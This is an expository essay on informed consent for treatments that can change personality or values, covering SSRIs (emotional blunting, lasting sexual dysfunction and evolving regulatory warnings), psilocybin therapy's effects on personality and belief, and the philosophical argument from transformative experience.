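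Later research gives some support to the old assumption. *Change in self-reported personality during major depressive disorder treatment* (2018) pooled data from 300 patients who had received either psychotherapy or drugs. It scored the items about demoralisation, roughly feeling beaten and hopeless, separately from the rest of the personality scales. Demoralisation changed by 0.41 standard deviations and the remaining traits by less than 0.19. Much of the apparent change in personality may therefore be patients regaining hope.

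That could explain Tang's result only if paroxetine relieved demoralisation in a way the depression scale missed. This is quite possible, because the scale also counts symptoms such as poor sleep and loss of appetite. But *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms* controlled for three measures of psychological symptoms at once and still found that paroxetine reduced neuroticism more than placebo did. It also found that lower neuroticism could not fully explain the drug's effect on two of the three measures, so personality change is probably not the whole mechanism.

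Trials in people who are not depressed have found less. Knorr, Vinberg and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits*, gave 80 healthy people, each with a depressed parent or sibling, either the SSRI escitalopram or a placebo for four weeks. Neuroticism did not change significantly. Agreeableness rose slightly, but the rise was not significant after correcting for the number of traits tested. The paper also describes two small earlier trials in healthy volunteers. In one, 26 people on paroxetine became more sociable and had fewer negative feelings than 25 on placebo. In the other, which had only 20 participants, those on citalopram became more self-directed.

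Four weeks on a modest dose may be too short to show much. Still, the evidence that SSRIs alter personality is much stronger for depressed patients than for healthy people.

Psychotherapy can change personality too. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (2017) combined 207 studies, mostly of clinical treatments, and found an average change of 0.37 standard deviations over about 24 weeks. The amount of change differed little between types of therapy. One of the researchers, Brent Roberts, told the University of Illinois News Bureau that about three months of treatment raised emotional stability by half as much as it normally rises over a whole adult life. If a personality change of that size calls for a warning, therapists should give one too.

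### Feeling less

Some patients report that an antidepressant has made them numb, flat or detached. Doctors call this emotional blunting, and it affects good feelings as well as bad ones. For example, someone might feel little at a funeral and just as little at the birth of a grandchild. *Emotional blunting in patients with depression. Part IV* adds that patients may become indifferent to people and events that ought to matter to them. This indifference is a nontrivial change in preferences.

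Estimates of how many people on antidepressants experience emotional blunting vary widely. De las Cuevas cites one survey in which nearly half of treated patients reported it, another of 1,829 antidepressant users in which about 60% did, and an international survey of 953 people in which 71% did. The higher figures may be too high, because people with a complaint are more likely to answer a survey about side effects, and respondents have to remember how they felt before treatment. Drug companies also have an interest in the subject. *Emotional blunting in patients with depression. Part I* (Christensen, Ren and Fagiolini, 2022) used a self-completed online survey, and two of its three authors worked for Lundbeck, which makes antidepressants.

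Depression itself can make people feel numb, so patients have no obvious way to tell by looking inward whether the illness or the drug is responsible. *Emotional Blunting in Hong Kong Patients with Major Depressive Disorder* describes a survey in which about 56% of patients blamed their depression for the blunting, while 45% thought their antidepressant was harming their emotions. *Emotional Blunting in Patients With Major Depressive Disorder* discusses a study of 669 patients on antidepressants in which blunting was associated with more severe remaining depression. But De las Cuevas notes that blunting often begins after a patient starts the drug or takes more of it, may ease on a lower dose, and can occur in people whose low mood has gone.

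If a doctor mistakes numbness caused by an antidepressant for remaining depression, she may raise the dose and make the numbness worse. If she makes the opposite mistake, she may take an effective drug away from someone who is still ill.

Experiments on healthy volunteers avoid this confusion, because they have no depression left over. Langley, Armand and colleagues (2023), in *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, gave 32 people escitalopram and 34 a placebo for about 26 days. The volunteers then played games in which they learned by trial and error which choices paid off. Langley and colleagues estimated each group's reinforcement sensitivity, meaning how strongly past rewards and punishments steer the next choice. In a simple model of this kind, the probability of choosing option A over option B is

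P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(V_A − V_B)))

where V_A and V_B are the values the player has learned to expect from each option, and s is the sensitivity. Suppose that A has proved better than B by 0.5. A player with a sensitivity of 4 will pick A about 88% of the time, and a player with a sensitivity of 2 only about 73% of the time. Both have learned the same thing, but the second player acts on it less.

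Escitalopram lowered this sensitivity in two different games. In one, the usual counts of errors and switches did not differ, and the effect appeared only in the model. In the other, volunteers on the drug were less likely to repeat a choice that had just brought a reward. The drug had no significant effect on memory, attention or impulse control. Langley and colleagues suggest that weaker responses to reward and punishment may underlie the blunting that patients describe. This link is plausible, but choosing between symbols on a screen is very different from caring about one's children.

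*Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram* reports a similar experiment, in which 32 healthy volunteers took escitalopram and 32 took a placebo. The escitalopram group learned less from punishment than the placebo group, whereas Langley and colleagues found no difference between their groups in how fast people learned from reward or punishment. Both experiments found that SSRIs affect learning from outcomes, but the effects they found were different.

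There is less evidence on moral judgement. Langley and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Molly Crockett and others in which a single dose of an SSRI made healthy people more averse to harming others when they judged moral dilemmas. Langley's volunteers showed no change in moral judgement after 26 days on escitalopram. The tasks differed, so the later result does not refute the earlier one. But patients take these drugs for months, so a finding from one dose is a poor guide to how the drugs affect their values.

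### Feeling like oneself on Prozac

In *Listening to Prozac* (1993), the psychiatrist Peter Kramer described patients who seemed to have become different people on fluoxetine, sold as Prozac. One of them, whom he called Tess, had spent her life looking after others and had been unhappy in love. On the drug she became relaxed, sociable and confident. Some months after stopping it she told him, "I'm not myself," by which she meant that her real self was the person she had been on Prozac.

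Kramer's patient Sam is a better test of consent. He was an architect who enjoyed pornography and saw this as part of his independence of mind, although his wife disliked it. Prozac relieved his depression, but he also lost his interest in pornography. He was grateful for the recovery but disconcerted that something he had long defended as his own now looked like a symptom. He had asked for help only with depression, and nobody had asked him whether he would accept other changes.

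Kramer chose his stories because they were striking, so they don't show how often such changes happen. What Tess said is also hard to interpret. A patient who feels unlike herself off an antidepressant may have lost her true self, but she may also be relapsing or, in the first weeks after stopping, going through withdrawal.

The philosopher and physician Carl Elliott had two worries about Kramer's account. He argued that he would be troubled even if a drug gave him a better personality, because it would not be *his* personality. He also worried about alienation, and imagined an accountant in an Illinois suburb who looks at his house and lawnmower and wonders whether this is all there is. Perhaps the man's life really is empty, and unease is the right response to it. If so, a psychiatrist who treated his unease as a problem with his brain chemistry and prescribed Prozac would make him comfortable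 with a life he has good reason to question.

The philosopher David DeGrazia replied in 2000 that Elliott's first worry assumes a fixed self that people must discover and stay true to. He argued that people also make themselves, by choosing projects, habits and traits to cultivate. He imagined Marina, who is not ill but wants to be more outgoing and confident, and decides to take Prozac. If this is her own considered project, DeGrazia argued, the resulting personality is authentically hers. In *Human Identity and Bioethics* (2005), he wrote that such a choice is autonomous if the person identifies with the preference she acts on, and if that identification does not come mainly from influences she would find alienating if she thought carefully about them. Marina's choice might fail this test if she had picked up her wish to be bubblier from drug advertisements.

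DeGrazia's reply to the first worry is convincing for Marina, because she wants the change itself. It is much less convincing for Sam, who chose relief from depression but whose sexual taste also changed. Most patients are more like Sam, and DeGrazia's argument can apply to them only if someone tells them beforehand what else might change.

Even perfect disclosure would not solve the problem raised by Elliott's accountant. He could understand everything about Prozac, identify wholeheartedly with his wish to feel content, and still lose a discontent that reflected something true. This objection has little force when a patient is too depressed to get out of bed, but more when the patient is mildly unhappy for good reasons.

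Unlike Tess, patients with blunted emotions often say they feel *less* like themselves on the drug. De las Cuevas adds that one person can hold both views at different times. Blunting may be a relief in a crisis, when feelings are overwhelming, but alienating two years later, when the crisis is over and the patient is still taking the drug. Agreement in the first week is therefore poor evidence of what the patient would agree to later.

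### What patients are told

Doctors have prescribed SSRIs since the late 1980s, but official advice about their effects, including withdrawal, has changed slowly. Until 2019, NICE, the body that writes treatment guidelines for England, told doctors that withdrawal symptoms were usually mild and passed in about a week. It now warns that for some people they are severe and last for months. *Continuing antidepressants or not* (2026), in an Australian journal for family doctors, argues that studies of stopping antidepressants still mistake withdrawal for relapse, since both can cause anxiety and low mood. A patient told only about relapse may conclude that she needs the drug permanently.

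Lasting sexual dysfunction is a clearer case. Sexual problems are common while people take SSRIs and usually go away after they stop, but some patients report genital numbness, loss of desire or other difficulties that continue for months or years. Patients and some doctors call this post-SSRI sexual dysfunction (PSSD). A permanent loss of sexual desire changes what a person wants, so it belongs with the other changes in this debate, even though leaflets list it with physical side effects such as dry mouth.

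Warnings about it spread from one country to the next over several years.

| Date | Place | Action |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | New Zealand | Advisory committee recommended updating doctors' data sheets |
| By January 2020 | European Union | Regulator agreed to ask companies to mention the problem on labels |
| 2021 | Canada | Regulator decided to recommend that health professionals tell patients |
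| May 2024 | Australia | Regulator aligned the warning across SSRIs and related drugs |
| October 2026 | United Kingdom | Regulator announced that some leaflets would use the term "PSSD" |

The European wording disappointed the psychiatrist David Healy, who had campaigned for it. In a letter to the regulator, he called it "very minimal" (Healy, 2020). When once asked whether leaflets would ever use the name PSSD, the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), had said it was not responsible for naming medical conditions. After patients and families complained about the leaflets, an expert group reviewed the warnings for 28 antidepressants and recommended changes.

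MHRA's *Antidepressants* (2026), published on 15 October, now tells doctors to discuss the risks of lasting sexual dysfunction and suicidal thoughts when they start a patient on an antidepressant, change the dose or next review the treatment. Both risks had been known for years. A boxed warning in the patient leaflet and a separate patient card will also cover suicidal thoughts. Another leaflet on benefits and risks should follow in 2027 to support the conversation with the doctor.

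The review did not cover emotional blunting. De las Cuevas recommends that doctors discuss it before treatment, particularly if the patient may take the drug for a long time, and ask about it at follow-up with open questions. Patients may not mention it unprompted, since it is hard to describe and easy to get used to. Some ethicists argue that psychedelics need no special consent because doctors routinely prescribe SSRIs without any such discussion, but that practice may itself be a mistake.

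The sexual warnings took so long partly because the effect is hard to study. Between 50% and 70% of people with depression have sexual problems anyway, according to Medsafe, so a doctor can easily blame the illness. Medsafe also cites an argument by Healy and Derelie Mangin that health professionals do not routinely ask whether sexual function has returned after a patient stops the drug. Patients who raise the matter themselves have sometimes been ridiculed. Between 1992 and 2021, the Dutch centre for side-effect reports received 86 reports of sexual problems that continued after patients stopped taking an SSRI, 80 of them from patients. Such reports are often anonymous, which the campaigning website RxISK says makes them easy for regulators to dismiss.

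Doctors who have not heard of an effect do not ask about it, so few cases reach the regulator, and the regulator sees no reason to warn doctors. One Dutch woman in her twenties wrote, "I have not been informed about this risk in advance." Her doctor may have been honest with her. Under any legal standard of disclosure, a doctor can pass on only what somebody has already found out, so a patient can consent carefully, voluntarily and with a good understanding of what she was told, yet not know about the effect she would have cared about most.

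Nobody knows how common PSSD is. The Australian regulator thinks it is rare but probably under-reported. Even a rare effect can reach many people when a drug is this widely used. If one user in a thousand developed PSSD, about 500 of the New Zealanders who took these drugs in 2024 would be affected. It would have been wrong to wait for a reliable figure before warning anyone, and Canada's regulator did not. It reviewed 58 case reports, judged 43 of them possibly linked to the drugs, and could neither confirm nor rule out that the drugs were the cause. It still decided that patients should be told about both the possible risk and the uncertainty.

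Warnings can also do harm, since they may frighten patients into refusing or abruptly stopping a drug that would help them. Healthcare Today's *Antidepressant packaging and leaflets to be updated after extensive review* (2026) reports that Alison Cave, the MHRA's chief safety officer, stressed that the aim was not to put people off and that for most patients the benefits outweigh the risks. The 2027 leaflet will go to people already taking antidepressants as well as to new patients. Someone who started in 2005 agreed to the drug as doctors understood it then. She can now decide again with better information, but that may come too late if she already has an effect she would have wanted to avoid and stopping the drug no longer reverses it.

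## What do psychedelic treatments show about sudden changes of outlook?

A patient can try an SSRI for a few weeks and then decide whether to continue, but she cannot stop a full dose of psilocybin once she has swallowed it. Smith and Sisti (2021) report in *Ethics and ego dissolution* that most participants in several trials ranked the treatment among the most meaningful events of their lives. They argue that patients should have a fuller consent process than psychiatry normally uses, one that covers possible changes of personality and outlook. What doctors should tell patients depends on how often these changes occur, and the measured changes are less dramatic than participants' accounts.

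### Personality after psilocybin

The best-known evidence that one dose can change personality comes from *Mystical experiences occasioned by the hallucinogen psilocybin* (2011), by MacLean, Johnson and Griffiths. They pooled two double-blind trials in which 52 healthy volunteers who had never taken a hallucinogen took a high dose of psilocybin. The volunteers had at least eight hours of preparation. During the session they lay on a couch with an eye mask and listened to music. They completed a personality questionnaire at screening, one to two months after the high dose, and again more than a year later.

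The volunteers' openness to experience rose by 2.8 points, on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. Openness covers imagination, curiosity, love of art and tolerance of other people's values. The other four broad personality traits did not change significantly. Some volunteers had only a placebo, a stimulant or a very small dose of psilocybin in their first session. Their openness did not rise significantly after it, so taking part was probably not enough to cause the increase.

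All of the average increase in openness came from the 30 volunteers who had what the researchers call a complete mystical experience, with high scores for feelings such as unity, sacredness and a sense of having learned something true. They gained 5.7 points and were still 4.2 points above their starting level about 16 months later. The other 22 did not change significantly. Openness normally falls by about one point per decade, so a lasting gain of four points is large.

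But researchers can't randomly assign people to have a mystical experience, so the volunteers who had one may already have been readier to change. They were also unusual. Ninety per cent regularly prayed, meditated or went to religious services or discussion groups, and their openness was well above average before they took anything.

Other results conflict. *Effects of Ayahuasca on Personality* mentions a later placebo-controlled trial in which conscientiousness rose significantly one month after psilocybin, but openness did not. *Sustained effects of single doses of classical psychedelics in humans* describes a ten-year follow-up of 247 people who had taken LSD, in which only the 23% who took it again showed positive changes in personality. Continued use, or the traits of people who continue, may therefore matter more than the first dose.

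Depressed patients changed in more ways than MacLean's volunteers. *Effects of psilocybin therapy on personality structure* (2018) reports on 20 patients whose depression had resisted other treatment. Three months after two doses, they were less neurotic, more extraverted and more open. Those who had found the session most insightful tended to change most in neuroticism and extraversion. Ratings of mystical-type experience did not predict openness, although they had for MacLean's volunteers. The trial had no control group, and everyone knew what they were taking.

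Weiss, Ginige and colleagues (2023), in *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment*, add that openness increased in that trial in only two of its components, a preference for variety and liberal rather than conservative values. A conservative patient might want to know about the shift in values before agreeing to treatment for depression.

Weiss and colleagues analysed a trial that compared psilocybin with the SSRI escitalopram in depressed patients. Thirty patients had two 25 mg doses of psilocybin, three weeks apart, and daily placebo capsules. Another 29 had two token 1 mg doses of psilocybin and daily escitalopram. Both groups had the same psychological support.

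| Average change at six weeks, on five-point scales | Psilocybin | Escitalopram |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | −0.63 | −0.38 |
| Introversion | −0.38 | −0.20 |
| Disagreeableness | −0.47 | −0.26 |
| Openness | +0.23 | +0.28 |
| Absorption | +0.32 | +0.09 |

The psilocybin group changed more on most of these traits, but none of the differences between the groups met the researchers' own threshold for statistical significance. Absorption, the tendency to become immersed in imagination, art or nature, came closest. Six months later, neuroticism had fallen by almost exactly the same amount in both groups. With 59 patients, the trial could easily have missed a real difference, but its results are still some evidence against the view that psilocybin changes personality far more than an SSRI does. Openness also rose in the escitalopram group, although SSRIs don't usually raise it, so the psychological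 support may have caused the increase in both groups.

### Do people change their beliefs?

A person can become more open without changing her mind about God or the soul, so researchers have asked about beliefs separately. In one online survey, 36% of respondents said they had been non-believers before a psychedelic experience, and 13% said they were non-believers after it. This drop may overstate how often beliefs change, because the researchers had advertised the survey as one about changes of belief, and respondents were remembering an experience from more than eight years earlier on average.

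In *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021) improved on this by questioning people before as well as after. They recruited people about to attend a psychedelic ceremony or retreat and asked how far they agreed with statements about reality, such as that the mind is entirely a product of the brain. Four weeks after the ceremony, respondents had moved away from physicalism, the view that everything is ultimately physical, by 0.33 standard deviations. After six months the shift was 0.46, and 0.73 among first-time users. Belief in fate also rose at four weeks, but in the whole group it had returned to about its starting level by six months.

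The survey had 866 participants, but these before-and-after comparisons used only 122 of them. People whose outlook had changed may have been more willing to keep answering. The survey also had no comparison group of people who attended a retreat without taking a drug.

Timmermann and colleagues therefore added belief questions to the trial that Weiss later analysed for personality. Patients on psilocybin moved away from physicalism by 0.45 standard deviations, while those on escitalopram moved by a nonsignificant 0.2. The difference between the groups was significant at p = 0.041 on a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.08, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

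Nayak, White and colleagues (2024), in *Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but do not Change Atheist-Believer Status*, then followed 657 people who planned to take psilocybin outside a laboratory. Their advertisements did not mention beliefs. Non-believers made up 24.4% of participants before the experience and 25.4% two to three months later, while believers went from 46.1% to 46.6%. The results were similar among the 172 participants who had never taken a psychedelic before. Views on whether the mind is separate from the body did not change significantly either.

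Participants did become more inclined to think that other things are conscious. The largest shift was for insects, at 0.35 standard deviations, and the shifts for fungi and plants were smaller. Such a change could matter a good deal to how someone lives, whatever her stated religion.

Nayak and colleagues also noticed that people in the earlier survey described their old selves as less inclined to see consciousness in other things than people in the new study were before taking psilocybin. Their ratings of their later selves looked ordinary. Perhaps people who really had been sceptical were more likely to answer a survey about changed beliefs. But people may also remember having been more sceptical than they were, which makes the change seem larger and makes a better story. If so, a patient's sincere account is poor evidence of how much psilocybin changed her.

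*Psychedelics linked to religious disaffiliation—but not spiritual change—in large-scale study* (Dolan, 2025) describes a larger study that supports the same conclusion. Aaron Cherniak and Pehr Granqvist surveyed 9,732 British and American adults twice, two months apart. Recent psychedelic use did not predict any change in how religious or spiritual people considered themselves. In two older British cohorts, people who had used psychedelics were more likely to have left a religion, but so were people who had used cannabis or amphetamines.

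On this evidence, doctors should not tell patients that psilocybin commonly turns atheists into believers, but they cannot promise that it won't. Averages can hide changes in both directions, since the percentages would be unchanged if ten people found God and ten lost their faith. Most of Nayak's participants had used psychedelics before, and only 657 of the nearly 8,000 people who answered the first questionnaire completed the last. Neither Nayak's participants nor Cherniak and Granqvist's were patients in a course of therapy where a therapist helped them interpret what they had seen.

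### When the change is unwelcome

Smith and Sisti give two examples of patients who might regret a change of belief. An atheist might come to believe in God and find that her new faith disrupts her closest relationships. A religious patient who regards mystical experience as a divine gift might be troubled to find that a capsule can produce such an experience. The second patient could lose something important without acquiring any new belief about God.

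Some people find the experience itself terrible. Smith and Sisti cite a survey of 1,993 people about bad experiences with psilocybin, mostly in recreational use. Of these, 39% ranked their worst "trip" among the five most challenging experiences of their lives, and three people gave accounts consistent with lasting psychosis. Because the survey was about bad experiences, these figures don't show how common such outcomes are among users in general, let alone among carefully screened patients. No trial had reported psychosis when Smith and Sisti wrote, but trials usually exclude people at high risk of it.

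Patients have also relived traumatic events during sessions, and a few have had apparent memories of trauma that were new to them. Sometimes their therapists could not tell whether the memories were accurate. These memories also change what patients believe, and that change could be worse than a new opinion about consciousness, because a woman who leaves a session believing that her father abused her may act on that belief for the rest of her life.

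Distress and valued change can also occur together. *Strategies for resolving challenging psychedelic experiences* reports on people who attended psilocybin retreats in the Netherlands and Mexico and described both significant personal transformation and distress during the ceremonies. The researchers selected people who had experienced both, so the sample cannot show how common the combination is. Still, these cases show that asking a patient whether she was glad of the treatment could miss much of what happened to her.

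### Suggestion and the therapist's own worldview

Psychedelics make people more suggestible while the drug is active. One proposed explanation is a model called REBUS, short for "relaxed beliefs under psychedelics". According to this model, the brain normally gives its general assumptions a lot of weight against new evidence, and the drug reduces that weight. A simple version of the idea treats the new belief as a weighted average:

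new belief = (w × old belief + v × new evidence) / (w + v)

Here w is the weight of the old belief and v the weight of the new evidence. Suppose a patient rates the likelihood of a spiritual realm at 2 out of 10, and then has an experience that seems to point to 8. If her old belief has five times the weight of the experience, she ends up at 3. If the drug makes the weights equal, she ends up at 5.

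The formula doesn't determine what the new evidence will be. It might be a vision, the music, or a therapist's remark afterwards that many people meet God in these sessions. If the therapist instead said that the brain does strange things under psilocybin, the same patient's beliefs might shift in the opposite direction. The model is probably incomplete, since Timmermann and colleagues also found that some people became more certain of their beliefs after a ceremony, particularly that mind is present in all things. But it explains why the other people in the room could have so much influence on what a patient comes to believe.

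Timmermann's ceremony data fit this worry. People who felt more emotionally in tune with the group tended to shift their beliefs further, and the strength of this link depended on how prone they were to conform to their peers. Timmermann and colleagues did not measure what organisers, fellow participants or trial staff believed, and they acknowledge that patients may have absorbed the staff's views. So nobody knows how much of the shift away from physicalism was due to psilocybin and how much to the people around them.

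Weiss and colleagues' results are more reassuring. The day before the first dose, they asked patients how much they expected each treatment to help. In the escitalopram group, patients who expected more from the drug had larger falls in neuroticism, but expectations of psilocybin did not predict personality change in the psilocybin group. Weiss and colleagues speculate that the psilocybin experience was dramatic enough to overwhelm patients' expectations. They asked only about improvement in mental health, though, so their result has little bearing on whether expecting to find God makes a patient more likely to do so.

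Nayak and colleagues warn that groups might use psychedelics to convert people to a religion or a political ideology. Most therapists have no such aim, but they can still pass on a worldview without noticing. It seems reasonable for patients to know beforehand what kind of interpretation their therapist is likely to offer, just as they might ask whether a marriage counsellor disapproves of divorce.

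### What enhanced consent would include

Smith and Sisti's enhanced consent covers more than the usual list of side effects, which a psychiatrist prescribing an SSRI can go through in a few minutes. They suggest wording for five topics.

The clinician first tells the patient that, whether or not she is religious, she may feel that she is communicating with a higher power, losing her sense of self or discovering that everything is connected. He also tells her that people find such experiences hard to describe, so she may not fully understand beforehand what hers will be like. *Giving Consent to the Ineffable* examines the separate problem of whether consent is possible at all under those conditions.

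He then tells her that she may become lastingly more extraverted, more spiritual, more open to other points of view or more attached to nature, and that her family may see her as different. Many DBS candidates were never told about similar changes. But Smith and Sisti wrote before Nayak's 2024 study, and "You may become more spiritual" now needs an added sentence saying that most research following people over time has found little change in religious identity.

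Third, the clinician explains how the treatment works, including that its benefits may depend on the psychedelic experience and the changes in personality, and that suggestion may play a part. Patients rarely hear this kind of information about a drug, but it may be the most useful thing the clinician tells them. A patient who wants relief from depression but dreads becoming a different person needs to know that she may not be able to get that relief without risking that change.

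The fourth is touch. Many psychedelic therapists hold a patient's hand when she is frightened, but she can hardly give thoughtful permission in the middle of a session. Smith and Sisti want the therapist and patient to settle this beforehand. If she agreed to touch but refuses it during the session, the therapist must respect the refusal, even if the drug has impaired her capacity. If she declined touch but asks for it in distress, they think holding her hand may be acceptable, ideally after a second therapist has given an opinion. A refusal therefore overrides her earlier decision more readily than a request does, which makes sense because unwanted touch is usually a worse mistake than withholding touch she wants.

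Lastly, the clinician invites questions and asks, "Would any of these changes be difficult for you?" The answer could be used much like the list of feared losses that Merner and colleagues collected before DBS. It would be more useful if the clinician wrote it down and came back to it later.

Smith and Sisti also want patients to be told about the risks of severe anxiety, psychosis and reliving trauma, although their suggested wording doesn't cover these. They would treat the preparation sessions before dosing as part of consent, which gives patients several chances to ask questions.

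Marks, Brendel and Shachar (2024), in *Essentials of Informed Consent to Psychedelic Medicine*, argue that consent standards have lagged behind the push to make these drugs available. *Unique Ethical Concerns with Informed Consent for Psychedelics* summarises some of their advice. Clinicians should warn a patient that her personality may change, and also that someone might misuse or accidentally release her data, which could harm her at work or in court. Records of what she said about her family or faith during a session could be embarrassing. Marks and colleagues also recommend role play, simulations or open-ended quizzes to check patients' understanding. An open-ended quiz is much more informative than a signature, because a patient who cannot say in her own words how she might change has probably not taken in the warning.

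People will react differently to warnings of this kind. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum told PsychiatryOnline that lasting changes in personality or values may sound exciting to someone who seeks new experiences and terrifying to someone more conservative. The clinician can learn from either reaction what the patient has at stake.

It is unclear how far actual practice meets these standards. Smith and Sisti knew of no detailed review comparing consent procedures across psychedelic studies. Safety guidelines from early in the revival of this research called for extra time to explain the drug's effects and a detailed discussion of the range of possible experiences. MacLean's volunteers, for example, had eight hours of preparation. But some trials have deliberately told participants less than usual about the study design to make it harder for them to guess whether they had received the real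 drug. This may make the results less biased, but it is troubling when the treatment already requires an unusual degree of trust.

In the United States, Oregon and Colorado also allow supervised psychedelic use outside the conventional health care system. The information clients receive before consenting depends on what the state requires and what the person supervising the session chooses to explain, so they may not hear what a trial participant would.

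### The objection from ordinary psychiatry

Nobody asks for enhanced consent to SSRIs or psychotherapy, although the research on paroxetine and the review of 207 studies indicate that they change personality too. Demanding it for psilocybin could therefore look like prejudice. Smith and Sisti reply that the changes psychedelics cause differ in degree, kind and speed.

Later evidence has weakened their claim about degree. They relied on comparisons between separate trials, in which psilocybin appeared to raise extraversion and openness more than antidepressants did. When Weiss and colleagues compared psilocybin with the SSRI escitalopram in a single trial, openness rose slightly more on escitalopram. The trial was small, but nobody can now confidently tell a patient that psilocybin will change her personality more than an SSRI would.

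A difference in kind between psychedelics and escitalopram is easier to defend for the experience itself. People on escitalopram do not normally report meeting God or merging with the universe. It is much less certain that the two groups' beliefs differ in kind afterwards, given the one-tailed result and the studies that found no change in religious identity.

The argument from speed is the best of the three, because it holds even if psilocybin and slower treatments eventually produce equally large changes. A patient on an SSRI or in psychotherapy can notice in the second month that she is becoming someone she does not like, and stop. A psilocybin patient has at most the few weeks between two doses to reconsider, and the first dose may already have changed how she judges the second. She needs the information before treatment because she will have little opportunity to use it later.

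Gradual change, however, gives people time to react only if they notice it and know its cause. Patients with blunted emotions on an SSRI may not notice the change, or may not connect it to the drug. The comparison therefore supports a fuller discussion before both psychedelic and SSRI treatment.

### Could the warning bring about the change?

If psilocybin makes people suggestible, a clinician who tells a patient that she may become more spiritual might help cause that change. Smith and Sisti discuss the opposite possibility, that patients who learn about the role of suggestion will become harder to influence and so benefit less. They answer that doctors should not withhold information that matters to the decision, and that if full disclosure did reduce the benefit, researchers would learn something about how the drug works.

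Their first answer also applies to the opposite worry. Silence would not protect the patient from suggestion, because films, books and friends have already told most people that psychedelics are spiritual. A clinician's warning could even correct that impression if it includes the unexciting findings. Timing also matters, because a patient who hears the warning a week before the session can think about it, argue with it and decline the treatment. She can't properly do any of this if a therapist makes the same remark while the drug is active.

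Clinicians still need to word these warnings carefully. In Smith and Sisti's script, the clinician tells patients that embracing the experience is important to benefiting from it and that resisting can make it more frightening. This may be good advice for a difficult session, but a patient could easily hear it as an instruction to accept whatever she comes to believe. The clinician could guard against this by telling her not to fight the experience on the day and to be as sceptical as she likes afterwards. Researchers could also test whether warnings change beliefs by randomly assigning patients different wordings and questioning them before and after treatment.

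### Approval in the United States

By early December 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved psilocybin for any condition. Compass Pathways, which completed its application in November, and the Usona Institute are competing for the first approval, according to Parrish's *Will the first approved psychedelic become a blockbuster?* (2026). Psychiatric Times' *Looking Forward At COMP360 Psilocybin* (2026) links to a 27 November report that the FDA had shelved its fast-track voucher programme. That could leave both applications on the standard timetable, so a decision may take longer than either organisation had hoped.

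Approval would move psilocybin from trials, where researchers screen patients closely and prepare them at length, into clinics with less time and supervision. Smith and Sisti mention a proposal that the FDA attach a risk-management programme to any approval. They fear that enthusiasm might otherwise lead clinics to relax safeguards or change the dosing, and that people will be tempted to drop the therapy because of its cost. Clinicians do most of the explaining in the preparation sessions, so a clinic that dropped those sessions to save money would also lose much of the consent process.

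## Can a person consent to a change they cannot foresee?

A clinician can tell a patient everything researchers know about psilocybin, and she may still have little idea what the session will be like or what she will care about a year later. Some philosophers conclude that she cannot give informed consent to the treatment. Their argument starts from L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014), which is mostly about choices outside medicine, such as whether to have a child.

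### Knowing something new and wanting something new

Paul separates a change in what a person can know from a change in what she values. An experience is *epistemically* transformative if it teaches someone what something is like and she could not have learned this any other way. One of Paul's examples is the durian fruit. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience*, other people can tell you that durian smells like dead rats, but you have to taste it to know what it is like and how much you value it.

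An experience is *personally* transformative if it changes someone's core preferences, such as what she wants most. Eating durian seldom does this. Paul reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences that change someone's core preferences and also teach her what the experience is like, which she could not have known beforehand. In Paul's view, becoming a parent usually does both.

These experiences disrupt the usual way of making a big decision, which is to imagine each outcome, judge how good it would be and allow for how likely it is. A woman deciding whether to have a child can find out the chance of a difficult birth. But if Paul is right, she can't imagine what being a parent will be like for her, so she can't judge how good it would be. She also doesn't know whether to judge it by the preferences she has now or those she would have as a mother. Paul (2019) writes in *Reply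 to Symposiasts* that this leaves people "without an internal guide".

### The argument against informed consent

Applied to medicine, the argument runs as follows:

1. A patient gives informed consent only if she understands how the possible outcomes bear on her values.
2. Before a transformative treatment, she cannot know what an important part of the outcome will be like.
3. The treatment may also change the values by which she judges the outcome.
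4. So her consent to a transformative treatment is not informed.

A patient probably cannot know what a psilocybin session will be like. The philosopher Daniel Villiger, in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, points out that people without children have at least had some experience relevant to parenthood, such as losing sleep and looking after a younger brother or a pet. Nothing comparable prepares a patient for losing her sense of self. Kious, Peterson and McGuire (2024), in *Are Psychedelic Experiences Transformative?*, answer that every experience is new to some degree. Nobody who hasn't had appendicitis knows exactly what it is like, and people can learn something about psychedelics from books, films and other people's accounts. Novelty is a matter of degree, as they argue, but having her appendix out prepares a patient for a gallbladder operation much better than any film can prepare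 her for losing her sense of self.

However, the session is short, and most patients care far more about the years afterwards. A depressed patient may be able to foresee those years better than the argument implies, because she may remember being well. Villiger accepts that a change can restore an earlier self, but notes that the patient cannot know beforehand whether hers will.

### What people at retreats reported

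Whether psychedelics also change values is partly an empirical question. For *A Transformative Trip?* (2024), Neitzke-Spruill, Beit and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had taken psilocybin, the plant brew ayahuasca or both at organised retreats, and compared their accounts with Paul's definitions.

| What participants reported | Number out of 26 | One participant's example |
|---|---|---|
| An insight that seemed otherwise inaccessible | 20 | She felt as if she were in labour, and realised how much she had resented her mother |
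| Changed behaviour | 19 | She cancelled cable television and now plays music |
| Changed desires | 18 | She had drunk since she was 17, and alcohol became "irrelevant" |
| Changed values | 13 | He ended long friendships that seemed to be mainly about the past |
| Changed identity | 12 | He had chased money, and is now taking a master's degree in psychology |
| Changed beliefs | 10 | She gave up the narrow idea of God she had grown up with |

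All 20 people who described an otherwise inaccessible insight also reported at least one of the other changes, so they count as having had a transformative experience. This count is generous, because a single change in any category was enough, and a change such as cancelling cable television falls well short of a new set of core preferences. Neitzke-Spruill and colleagues also recruited participants through personal contacts, a mailing list about psychedelics and the retreat companies, and asked them about their most powerful experiences. The interviews therefore show that people can change in the ways Paul describes, but not how often they do.

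Twenty-one of the 26 said they had enough information beforehand and felt able to make an informed decision. They had read studies, listened to podcasts and questioned the organisers. One woman had two "bad trips" in three days and came home more "cold-hearted" and confrontational, a change she did not welcome. She still thought her research had prepared her to decide.

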